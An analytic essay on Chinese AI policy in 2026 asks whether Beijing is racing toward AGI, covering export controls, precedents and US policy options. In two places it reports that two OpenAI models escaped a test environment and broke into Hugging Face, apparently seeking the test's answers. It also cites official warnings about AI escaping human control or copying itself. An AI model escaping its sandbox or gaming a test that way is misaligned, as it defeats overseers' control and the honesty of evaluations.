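Chen calls for both stronger AI capabilities and tighter security. In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by Cowhig (2026), he urges national mobilisation, self-reliance and a "systemic leap in China's comprehensive artificial intelligence capabilities", with innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline. He does not propose a pause or a ceiling on capability. His practical proposals, listed in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), include stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, and more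 research on chips, software and the basic principles of AI.

Chen wants faster progress on laws that cover AI research and development as well as the use of AI. Depending on the wording, such a law could end the exemption that laboratories have had since 2023, which could later slow research.

Chen's support for faster development may partly reflect convention. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, notes that Chen follows all the codes of official language and borrows phrases from Xi's July speech in Shanghai. A minister could hardly contradict Xi by calling for a slowdown. Chen's essay is therefore better evidence of the Party's agreed position than of his private opinion.

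Other official statements from 2026 combine speed and control in the same way. *信息量密集！围绕人工智能 多部门最新部署* (2026), a state television summary, reports that the NDRC promised faster innovation, quicker work on an AI law and stronger risk monitoring. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, denies that control means putting AI in shackles and compares the technology to a horse that should run both fast and steadily. The emphasis may have shifted slightly since then. On 1 December, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), an article in *People's Daily*, called safety and control increasingly an important precondition for AI's "high-quality development". A precondition may be stricter than a baseline, but one article does not establish a change of policy.

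### Why the same fear could speed China up

A Party worried about its survival has to consider what happens if someone else builds AGI first. If China held back, the Party would avoid the risk of a Chinese AGI it could not govern, but it would still face the risk of an American one. If Chinese leaders thought AGI was coming anyway, they might decide it was safest to build their own and keep it under Party supervision.

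Party leaders might also expect AGI to strengthen their rule. The Party depends on large numbers of censors, police and local officials, who are expensive and sometimes disobedient. AI that did their work reliably would reduce that dependence. This is a reason to pursue AGI only if leaders believe the system would stay obedient, while the case for restraint depends on them believing it would not.

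The internet is the main precedent for optimism that China can develop advanced AI under Party control. In 2000, when China had fewer than 20 million internet users, President Bill Clinton joked that controlling the internet there would be like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. The Party blocked many foreign sites, made Chinese companies responsible for what their users posted, and linked accounts to real identities. By 2021 China had more than a billion internet users and some of the world's largest internet companies, and the Party was still firmly in power. Model registration works in much the same way, by making companies responsible for what their models write.

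The comparison with the internet is weaker for AGI than for chatbots. The police could find and frighten people who posted forbidden material online, but if an AI system acted on its own, they could arrest only its makers. Beijing also had decades to adapt to the internet and could watch other countries use it first. It might have much less time with AGI, especially if AI begins to improve itself. The Party's handling of the internet shows that it does not avoid a technology just because it looks politically dangerous at first, but is weaker evidence on whether the Party could control a system that outperformed its own officials.

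### Telling restraint from supervised acceleration

A government could use the phrase "safe and controllable" whether it wanted to hold AI back or speed it up under supervision. Officials' actions inside laboratories, before any model reaches the public, are better evidence of what the government wants.

| Evidence | Restraint | Supervised acceleration | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
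| Rules on training | Limits on how capable or large a model may be | Checks shortly before or after release | The 2023 measures apply to public services |
| A model too dangerous to release | The developer has to stop work on a successor | Ministries use the model, and the developer continues | No publicly known case |
| Computing power | A cap for each laboratory, including on Chinese chips | More chips for approved laboratories | Limits on Nvidia imports, but active support for Chinese chips |
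| Researchers | Officials move them to other work | They stay in China and continue | Reported travel limits; state investment in DeepSeek and Zhipu |

Most of this evidence supports the view that the Party is speeding up AI development while supervising it. Even the import limits, which have left frontier laboratories with less computing power, reserve the imported chips for training. A government trying to hold back AI capability would more likely have barred the chips from being used for training.

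China can speed up AI development under supervision without racing to AGI. Chen's "systemic leap" could mean better cyber defence, factory software and military systems rather than AGI. The AI law that the NDRC has promised to speed up should be better evidence than another speech. If the law required permission for large training runs and gave officials grounds to refuse it, fear of losing control would have begun to limit research.

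## Whether China would change course if AGI looked close

China's government has kept hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong, which suggests that it does not expect AGI soon. But it could change its mind quickly, as it did at the end of 2022, when it dropped its zero-Covid policy within a few weeks after defending it for almost three years. Its present AI goals, set while AGI seems distant or uncertain, may therefore be a poor guide to what its leaders would do if they became convinced that AGI was close.

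### Why a fast follower can look uninterested

A fast follower can save a lot of money by letting others find out which route to a technology works, then copying it quickly. Suppose ten research approaches might lead to AGI, each costs the same to try, and only one works. A country that tries them in random order will pay for five or six on average, while a country that waits will pay for one. Until someone succeeds, the follower spends little, sets no target dates and talks mostly about using existing technology, much as a country with no interest in AGI would.

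Yao Shunyu's claim that Chinese teams can quickly copy a proven approach has held up fairly well. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and world order, reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on part of CyberGym, a test of skill at finding software flaws. It beat Anthropic's Mythos 5, which belongs to the family of models whose hacking skills had alarmed Washington earlier in the year. The result shows how soon a Chinese company could match a particular skill, though one test doesn't establish that the two models are equal overall.

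Waiting makes sense only if coming second does little harm. If AI capability doubled every two years, a lag of six months would leave the leader about 19% ahead. If AI began to improve itself and capability doubled every three months, the same lag would leave the leader four times as capable. These numbers are only illustrations, since there is no agreed unit of capability. A government could therefore be right to follow today and still have good reason to change course next year.

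Some Party writers already see following others as a weakness. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, a discussion in a sister magazine of the Party journal *Qiushi*, Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote that China had long been used to "follow-style innovation". He argued that China was good at making engineering improvements to technologies that others had pioneered, and that this left it struggling to catch up whenever a new generation of technology arrived.

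A government that was deliberately waiting to copy AGI would keep its companies ready to act. China has the researchers and laboratories, but its import limits leave the laboratories short of chips. So China may be a follower more because of circumstances than because of a plan.

### The atomic bomb and the satellite

People who expect a sudden change of course usually cite "two bombs, one satellite", the Cold War programme that Zhu Songchun held up as a model for his own work. The "two bombs" were nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them.

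| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1955 | Mao Zedong and other leaders decide to develop nuclear weapons |
| October 1956 | China sets up a missile research academy under Qian Xuesen |
| October 1957 | The Soviet Union agrees to help with nuclear and missile technology |
| June 1959 | Moscow refuses to hand over a prototype bomb |
| Summer 1960 | Moscow withdraws its experts |
| November 1962 | Premier Zhou Enlai takes charge of a special commission for the bomb |
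| 16 October 1964 | First atomic test |
| 27 October 1966 | A missile carries a live nuclear warhead to its target |
| 17 June 1967 | First full test of a hydrogen bomb |
| 24 April 1970 | First satellite |

Several conditions made this possible. American officials had hinted at using nuclear weapons against China during the Korean War and again over Taiwan, so the leadership saw a threat to its survival. The bombing of Hiroshima had shown that a nuclear weapon would work. The Soviet Union trained Chinese specialists and supplied equipment before it withdrew its help. Some of the most important scientists had studied in the West, including Qian, who returned from California in 1955. Zhou's commission could give orders to any ministry, and the leadership kept paying for the work through a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

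The nuclear weapons programme is a less encouraging precedent for a late dash to AGI than people often assume. China took almost ten years to go from decision to first test, and tested its bomb 19 years after the United States. The bomb was still useful because even a small arsenal deters an enemy with a much larger one. Nobody knows whether a late AGI would offer similar protection. Building AGI second would still be very useful if the technology mainly brought economic growth, but it might be worth little if the first country could use its AGI to disable rivals' weapons or networks.

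The Chinese chip industry is the main historical evidence that a pivot might fail. The state has backed it with a national fund since 2014, and the leadership has clearly wanted it to succeed, yet Chinese companies still cannot make enough advanced chips. Chipmakers have to produce millions of nearly perfect devices cheaply, year after year, whereas a nuclear bomb programme needed only a few working devices at almost any price. Frontier AI is closer to the chip case because it needs a very large supply of advanced chips.

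A milder precedent came in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. The State Council published its national AI plan 16 months later. The Politburo mentioned *tongyong rengong zhineng* only five months after ChatGPT appeared. Beijing does respond to foreign breakthroughs, but after these two it produced plans and local programmes rather than a crash effort on one technology.

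### What Beijing did after DeepSeek and Mythos

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Liang Wenfeng attended Li Qiang's meeting on the work report the same day, so his invitation could not have been a reaction to the model's success abroad, which came a week later. On 17 February he sat in the audience when Xi met the heads of private companies in Beijing, but he was not one of the six executives who spoke.

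Official policy over the next six months, up to the AI+ Opinions in August, stressed adoption and self-reliance. The reported travel limits suggest that the state treated DeepSeek as a national asset, but it did not give the company other developers' chips. However, R1 was a fairly weak test of whether China would change course, because it was a Chinese success achieved without a national project and gave leaders little reason to think their approach was failing.

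Anthropic's Mythos was a better test because an American company had a capability that China lacked and that could be used against Chinese networks. In May 2026 China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) explains that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. That month, Xi and Trump discussed AI guardrails at a summit. In June a vice-minister at the planning agency promised stronger prevention and said China would explore cooperation on AI oversight, according to ChinaTalk.

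The guidelines were probably being prepared before Mythos appeared, so it may not have caused them. Over the summer, regulators also considered their limits on foreign access to Chinese models. Rationed H200 imports were a small step toward greater capability. In late September, the two governments agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

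Beijing responded to Mythos mainly with regulation, diplomacy and cyber defence. It may have felt less need for a national project because Zhipu and Moonshot were closing the gap without one.

An accident in July produced a similar reaction. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, apparently to find material about the test. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an article on the *Qiushi* website, Zhong Yan (2026) compared the models to a student who breaks out of the exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. He accepted that loss of control was a real risk and blamed America's market-led approach for neglecting safety. But he insisted on faster governance as the answer and ruled out refusing to develop or use AI.

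### The results of autumn 2026

Starting in October 2026, American companies announced AI proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, followed by discoveries in cryptography. These results should be more persuasive than a better chatbot to anyone who doubts that current methods can produce original research. By early December Beijing had announced no new AI programme in response, but only two months had passed, and the government took more than a year to publish a plan after AlphaGo.

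The results also have to overcome considerable scepticism among Chinese policy intellectuals. In early October ChinaTechNews summarised an essay by the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who argued that generative models could handle only explicit and highly repetitive work, and that huge American investment had raised productivity in little besides the technology industry. The first claim is hard to maintain after the mathematical proofs, but the second could still persuade officials who judge AI by what it does for factories.

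Beijing also did not treat Trump's adoption of the name "Super Intelligence" as a challenge. A foreign ministry spokesperson said China respected the American wording, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

### What Xi and the Party newspaper said

On 9 January 2026, *People's Daily* published an exchange about superintelligence between Peng Fei, one of its commentators, and Zeng Yi, an AI safety researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Peng said that some developed countries had floored the accelerator (People's Daily 2026, Chinese text reproduced by Huanqiu). Zeng replied that it would be better to slow down a little and build a solid foundation for safety. He doubted that developers could control superintelligence by training it on human feedback, the main method in use.

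Zeng sharply distinguishes AGI from superintelligence. In the English excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he describes AGI as a tool with broad uses that approaches or reaches human intelligence. He says superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and resemble a living being with its own consciousness. Someone who accepts this distinction can support a national push for AGI and still oppose superintelligence. Similarly, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If AGI could quickly improve itself, though, the distinction would offer little safety.

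Zeng has warned about advanced AI for years, so the exchange mostly shows that the Party's newspaper would print a case for slowing down. Other Party media have been less friendly to the idea. In September, *Global Times* reported a warning from Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, according to Cowhig's translation. But it also attacked Anthropic's call for slower development as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in *The Straits Times*.

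Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, his first in-person appearance since the event began in 2018. He asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, and said that AI must always remain under human control. The official image of AI as a horse that should run both fast and steadily came from this speech. According to a *Qiushi* website commentary, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), AI needs both speed and stability, because speed alone is reckless and stability alone means stagnation.

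Much of the speech was about other countries. *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) reports that Xi wanted more help for poorer countries and criticised governments for "overstretching the national security concept". China promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and a new World AI Cooperation Organisation opened in Shanghai. None of this looks like preparation for a crash programme to build AGI.

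Yet the phrase "historical injustices" also suggests a motive for racing. Analysts cited in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) connect it with a long-standing Chinese account of how the country suffered by missing earlier technological revolutions. A leader who believes that account would find it very hard to watch the United States reach AGI alone. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk doubts that the speech would bind Xi if the stakes rose. He compares it to Xi's defence of open trade at Davos in 2017, which did not stop Beijing from putting economic pressure on South Korea, Japan and Australia.

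### The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion

The strongest warning appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion (智能爆发) AI might develop goals people did not expect and might even threaten human survival.

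*Zhineng* means intelligence, and *baofa* can describe a volcanic eruption, the outbreak of a war or any sudden surge. In English, "intelligence explosion" is a technical term for AI that improves itself faster and faster. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers prefer the looser "intelligence burst", which could refer to the present boom in AI. The context somewhat favours the technical meaning, because Qing writes earlier that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution and that traditional tests cannot predict the limits of their abilities. The choice of translation affects whether the article is about recursive self-improvement, but the warning about human survival is explicit either way.

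The article's authority is harder to judge. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan calls its language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet, but other readers think it expresses the journal's own view and does not announce a change of policy. The by-line gives no post or institution. In May, by contrast, *Qiushi* identified Yu Xiaohui (2026) as the president of a state research academy when it published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, in which he wrote that AI was a strategic question for the country.

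The idea was also less new than the reaction suggested, though *Qiushi* brought it to a much more political readership. In September 2024, a safety framework issued under the internet regulator's guidance said that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with people for control. The Straits Times reports that a 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and that an expert commentary on the regulator's website mentioned threats to human survival.

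Qing uses the warning to argue for international governance centred on the United Nations, and criticises countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. Both points are standard in Chinese diplomacy, so the article may have been partly an opening position for the Shenzhen meeting. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary said they wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

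If Chinese leaders expected an intelligence explosion, they might launch a national project to avoid losing the race, or they might seek a binding agreement with Washington because they feared losing control of AI. So far, Party media have used the idea of an intelligence explosion only to support agreements and regulation.

### Whether a late effort could succeed

A national effort could start with existing chips. Liang thought he would need 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a model of the largest American size. Even if an H200 did no more training work than a 950, the stock in Hong Kong would be enough for three such models. But American export licences restrict who can have those chips and where they can go, and Washington could revoke the licences as soon as it noticed a crash programme, so Beijing would have to import the chips before its intentions became obvious. After that it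 would depend on Chinese factories, which cannot expand output much within a year.

Electricity should not be a serious obstacle. Zhou describes a data centre in Finland that uses 75 megawatts for up to 60,000 chips, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate 600,000 chips would need 750 megawatts, a tiny amount for a country that added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025. Zhou thinks electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on AI worldwide. That may be true in the United States, but Yang lists power among China's strengths and advanced training chips among its weaknesses.

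Construction could be quick too. Elon Musk's xAI assembled a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months in 2024. If the Chinese state had the chips, it could probably have a very large cluster running within a year and a trained model some months later. Using the chips already scattered among local data centres would take longer, because engineers would have to move them or connect sites not designed to work together.

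Staffing a secret laboratory may be harder than building one. Many of the star researchers it would need have worked abroad, as ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang points out, so the security services might distrust them. The bomb programme relied on returned scientists despite the same difficulty, but it did not have to take them from successful private companies. Liang thinks DeepSeek does well because it gives its researchers a lot of freedom. Some of them might become less productive under military-style management.

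Copying would help most where the route was already clear. Published methods and distillation already help Chinese companies keep up. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would give China a finished system at once. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for much tighter security, asserts that the Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. That is an advocate's judgment, and it does not show how much spies could take. China calls American accusations of AI theft groundless.

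A government that stole an AGI would still need many chips to run it on a useful scale, and many more to improve it. If the American original were already designing its successor, the stolen copy might be out of date within months.

In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summed up a common American view that China had the talent, political will and long-term investment but lacked the best chips. That is still roughly right. China could probably mount an effort to match a system that someone else had shown to be possible, if it already had the chips when it began. Overtaking a leader whose AI was improving itself would be much harder.

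### Signs of a change of course

A real change of course would leave traces in how the state treats chips, laboratories and people.

| Sign | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Officials pool chips for one or two developers | No publicly known case; Beijing rationed H200s among several companies |
| Officials build up a large stock of foreign chips | No; they limited imports |
| A named national AGI project has a budget, a deadline and a responsible agency | No; the Five-Year Plan only encourages exploration |
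| The state takes control of a leading laboratory | No; it holds small stakes in some companies |
| Researchers face secrecy rules | Partly; reports describe travel limits, but scientists still publish |
| Companies stop releasing their best models | Regulators discussed limits in July, but leading models remained open |

The two signs that have partly appeared also have simpler explanations. A government would restrict travel if it only wanted to prevent the loss of valuable technology, and it would restrict access to models if it feared hackers. Pooled chips would be stronger evidence of a change of course, because other companies would have to give up computing power they badly want. In one of ChinaTalk's fictional scenarios, officials persuade other developers to hand over their computing power to Zhipu, and researchers on government projects surrender their passports.

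Secrecy could hide some of this. China kept its early bomb programme so secret that some of the scientists could not describe their work until decades later. But the absence of well-known people is harder to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the silence was a sign of work on a bomb. Chinese AI researchers publish so much that outsiders would soon notice if several of the best laboratories stopped publishing at the same time.

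## What US policy should do if China is not racing

If China is not racing toward AGI, the United States has one less reason to hurry, but analysts who agree on that disagree about what it should do. Some want the country to go slower and more safely. Others want it to compete over adoption and open-weight models, protect its lead in chips, or negotiate with Beijing. Some of these policies fit together, since a longer lead makes it safer to slow down, but others conflict. For example, Chinese companies can also use a strong American open-weight model for free, which could help them make up for the chips that Washington withholds.

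### Going slower

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, in The Wire China, call the story of a race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading". In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story does harm because it makes safety rules and international cooperation look like concessions to a rival. If China is not racing, US developers could take longer to test their systems and work out how to control them.

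The case for delay is that a society might not be able to recover from losing control of a system smarter than people. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment even though they were far from superintelligent. A year's delay would postpone the benefits of AGI, and some people would die waiting for treatments it might have found, but people could still build AGI afterward.

Evidence that China is not racing would probably not slow American companies by itself, because they mostly race one another. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Its scientists had feared a German bomb, but in late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned this, but almost all his colleagues stayed and continued the work. A slowdown would therefore need rules that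 bind every leading American developer, which the Trump administration has so far opposed.

### Competing on adoption and open models

In a Brookings article about China's "multiple AI races", Kyle Chan asks whether the United States is "even running the right race". He wants the government to offer grants, subsidised compute or other incentives to laboratories and start-ups that build strong open models. He also wants it to expand its work on technical standards for AI agents and connect that work with international standards bodies. Developers tend to build on whatever good model they can get cheaply, and by early 2026 they were uploading to Hugging Face more models derived from Chinese systems than from American ones.

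Chan also cites a projection that American spending on AI computing will exceed $2.8 trillion by 2029, and he fears that data centres could crowd out other investment and tie the whole economy to "a giant, risky bet on AGI". The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 weaken this objection somewhat, because they suggest that the spending is buying real research ability, but they do not show that investors will get their money back.

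Jeffrey Ding's work on China's "diffusion deficit" supports the adoption view, and so does his historical study, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and mechanical engineering skills more widely and became the leading economy. On this theory, Washington should train many ordinary engineers to use AI as well as support a few exceptional laboratories.

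Better adoption of AI would help the United States whether or not China wanted AGI, so it is the safest of the four policies. It would not be enough if AGI came soon and gave its first owner a decisive advantage, because there would be little time for AI to spread.

### Keeping the lead in chips

Another group accepts that China is behind, or not fully committed, and wants to keep it that way. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would probably need millions of chips. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while, and they might make that lead last.

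The United States could also use its lead to proceed more cautiously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one or two years would leave room to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) reaches a similar result with a simple mathematical model, in which the leading team can take more care the further ahead it is, if teams know how capable their rivals are.

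A lead in AI helps safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to take more time on safety. American companies were ahead of China throughout 2025 and 2026, and they used their lead mostly to release better products sooner.

### Seeking agreement with Beijing

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues that the United States and China should pursue practical cooperation while they compete. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue while incidents involving frontier systems multiplied.

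The last official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, showed how easily the two sides can talk past each other. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch in which Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat AI talks as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States treated them as a matter of national security and risk management.

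If China has no fixed plan to reach AGI first, it gives up less by accepting limits, so an agreement should be easier to reach now than after China decides to race. Checking compliance would be difficult, because satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether its chips are training a frontier model or serving chatbots. Negotiators would also have to decide what to do about open models and whether chip controls are negotiable, two questions that Brookings lists as unresolved.

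### A worked illustration

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the disagreement about China affects whether the United States should slow down. Let *B* be the benefit of extra time for safety, *L* the loss if China overtakes the United States, and *p* the added chance of being overtaken because the United States slows down. Slowing is worthwhile when *B* is greater than *p* × *L*. If *B* = 2 and *L* = 10, that means *p* must be below 0.2.

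| View of China | Reason for the value of *p* | *p* | Expected loss, *p* × *L* | Net result of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wants adoption | Beijing makes little use of an American delay | 0.05 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| It pursues AGI through state planning | Support is real but spread thinly over many routes | 0.15 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Its companies pursue AGI without a state push | DeepSeek or Zhipu might get past a slower leader | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0 |
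| It would pivot if AGI looked close | Beijing pools chips while the Americans wait | 0.30 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

If China would stay far behind even during an American delay, *p* is almost zero however badly Beijing wants AGI. This makes *p* different from the chance that China wins. The length of the delay also matters. With a six-month lead, the US could slow by one month at little risk, but slowing by a year could let a rival that kept its pace move ahead.

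If American companies slowed down and released less, though, Chinese companies might slow down too, because they would have less to copy. They now save time by copying methods that Americans have shown to work, and some have allegedly trained on the outputs of American models.

China's present goal is only one part of *p*. Suppose there is a chance *g* that someone in China is already making an all-out effort, a chance *v* that China would otherwise start one during the delay, and a chance *s* that such an effort would overtake the United States only because of the delay. Then:

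*p* = (*g* + (1 − *g*) × *v*) × *s*

| Case | *g* | *v* | *s* | *p* | Does slowing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.15 | Yes |
| China is certainly not racing now | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Not racing now, but very likely to pivot | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | No |
| As at the start, but with plenty of chips | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.30 | No |

Complete certainty that China is not racing today lowers *p* only from 0.15 to 0.12. A high chance that China pivots to racing, or a much larger supply of chips, would reverse the decision.

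The stakes matter just as much. Chan notes that nobody "won" the internet. If AGI were similar and *L* were only 4, slowing would be worthwhile up to *p* = 0.5. If the first country to get AGI could disable its rivals' weapons, *L* might be 40 and the limit would fall to 0.05. *B* could be small if developers spent the extra time on new products.

The result is also different for a company than for a country. If OpenAI slowed down alone, it could lose its position to Google within weeks, so its own *p* is high even if China does nothing. This is another reason for rules that apply to all US AI companies. An agreement under which China also slowed down would lower *p*, provided each side could verify the other's compliance.

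### Why China's goal may hardly matter

Military planners often prefer to judge a rival by what it can do, because intentions are hard to see and can change faster than armies or factories. Aschenbrenner applied this reasoning to AI, expecting that once China's leaders recognised the importance of AGI, they would make an extraordinary effort to build data centres faster than the United States and steal American methods. By this reasoning, a Five-Year Plan that suggests China is not racing should give US policymakers little reassurance.

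A capable Chinese model can also be dangerous even if its developer was not trying to build AGI, because attackers can use a good coding model to break into networks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

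Relying on China's stated aims is dangerous, but dismissing them would go too far, because capability depends partly on past goals. China has fewer advanced chips than it could have had in 2026 because its officials chose to limit imports, and that decision will affect what its laboratories can train for some time. Planning only for the worst case is also risky. In 1960 many Americans feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, although the Soviet Union had only a handful ready to fire. The United States went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built up its own force.

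RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, argued in a 2026 paper for keeping options open. That suits a government unsure which view of China is right. Some measures are useful under every view, without committing Washington to a crash programme or a slowdown. Better security against theft protects American models whether China is racing now or starts in 2028. The ability to track large stocks of chips is also useful in both cases, and negotiators would need it to check an agreement. Developers could prepare for a pause by agreeing which test results would trigger one.

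However, keeping options open can become an excuse for never choosing. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a government that waits for proof of a Chinese pivot may lose the chance to slow down safely. The approach works only if officials decide beforehand what evidence would make them act.

### Whether export controls delay China or push it to race

Supporters and critics of export controls disagree about whether they slow China down or speed it up. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure, arguing that they had given Chinese chipmakers the motivation and government support to develop faster. Neither Huang nor Amodei, who supports the controls, is neutral, because Nvidia sells chips that the controls restrict and Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers.

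There is strong evidence that restricting China's access to computing power delays its AI developers. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money, and by 2026 DeepSeek still had only about a twentieth of its American rivals' computing power. Tencent and Moonshot also expect delays from the new rule on remote access. But Chinese open-weight models were only about three months behind the best public American ones in December 2026, partly because the shortage of computing power made their developers more efficient.

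If US chip export controls had also given China a reason to race to AGI, Beijing would probably have responded by pooling its chips, stockpiling foreign ones and setting a date for AGI. It did none of these openly in the four years after the first broad controls of October 2022. Instead, it mainly supported domestic chips and limited foreign ones. So far, the controls have pushed China to race to develop its own chips rather than AGI.

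China's race to make its own chips began before the US export controls. It set up its national chip fund in 2014, so the controls strengthened an aim that Beijing already had. Selling China chips has not worked well either. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested in 2025 that selling China weaker chips would get its developers "addicted" to American technology. When Washington then allowed sales of the much better H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out.

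Bessent told CNBC that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. Chinese companies had asked for far more H200s than their government let them have, so the lack of orders reflects Beijing's policy more than weak demand.

Controls could still do more harm later. A China that made enough good chips would be free of American pressure, and its leaders might remember the controls as proof that Washington meant to hold China back. In the illustration, controls lower *s* but may raise *v*. Suppose that without controls *g* is 0.1, *v* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.6, which makes *p* about 0.17. If controls cut *s* to 0.4 and raise *v* to 0.3, *p* falls slightly to 0.15. If they raise *v* to 0.5 instead, *p* rises to 0.22 and slowing is no longer worthwhile.

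Whether export controls on chips help the United States on balance depends largely on when AGI arrives. If it arrives before Chinese factories catch up, the controls will have delayed China during the years that matter most. If it arrives in the late 2030s, the controls may have helped create an independent Chinese chip industry by then. Policymakers should therefore base their view of the controls at least as much on forecasts of AI progress as on what Beijing wants.

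### The understandings of autumn 2026

The United States and China have meanwhile started talking. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi came to Washington in September, and he and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

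The American account of the September visit is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes it as establishing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed on an incident channel and, according to the US government, on calling the technology "super intelligence".

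Xinhua's official account of the talks on 24 September is less specific. In it, Xi said that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue, discuss risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse, while keeping AI under human control. The account does not mention an incident channel or "super intelligence", and it uses the usual Chinese term for AI, *rengong zhineng*, even when reporting Trump's remarks.

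| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, an incident channel and a shared new name | Continued AI dialogue, joint prevention of misuse, human control |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", with people involved in military decisions | More communication and coordination against AI safety risks, human control |

The September documents differ partly because a fact sheet lists results that a government wants to advertise, while a Chinese readout summarises what the leaders told each other. The readout's omission of the channel is therefore weak evidence that Beijing rejected it. Its omission of the name is stronger evidence of disagreement, because the Chinese writers could easily have used the name if both sides had agreed to it.

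The November accounts differ more. Trump spoke of joint guardrails, which the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported as an agreement to work out joint safety measures, implying that the measures did not exist yet. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. Since Washington now uses that word for all AI, it is unclear whether they discussed systems far smarter than people or AI in general.

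Bessent gave the most definite American account, saying that both leaders wanted people involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The official Chinese text, which Xinhua published on the day of the meeting, does not mention guardrails or military AI. In it, Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for permanent human control. The text does mention "super intelligence" this time, but only in a summary of Trump's remarks, where he names it with farm products and energy as an area for cooperation.

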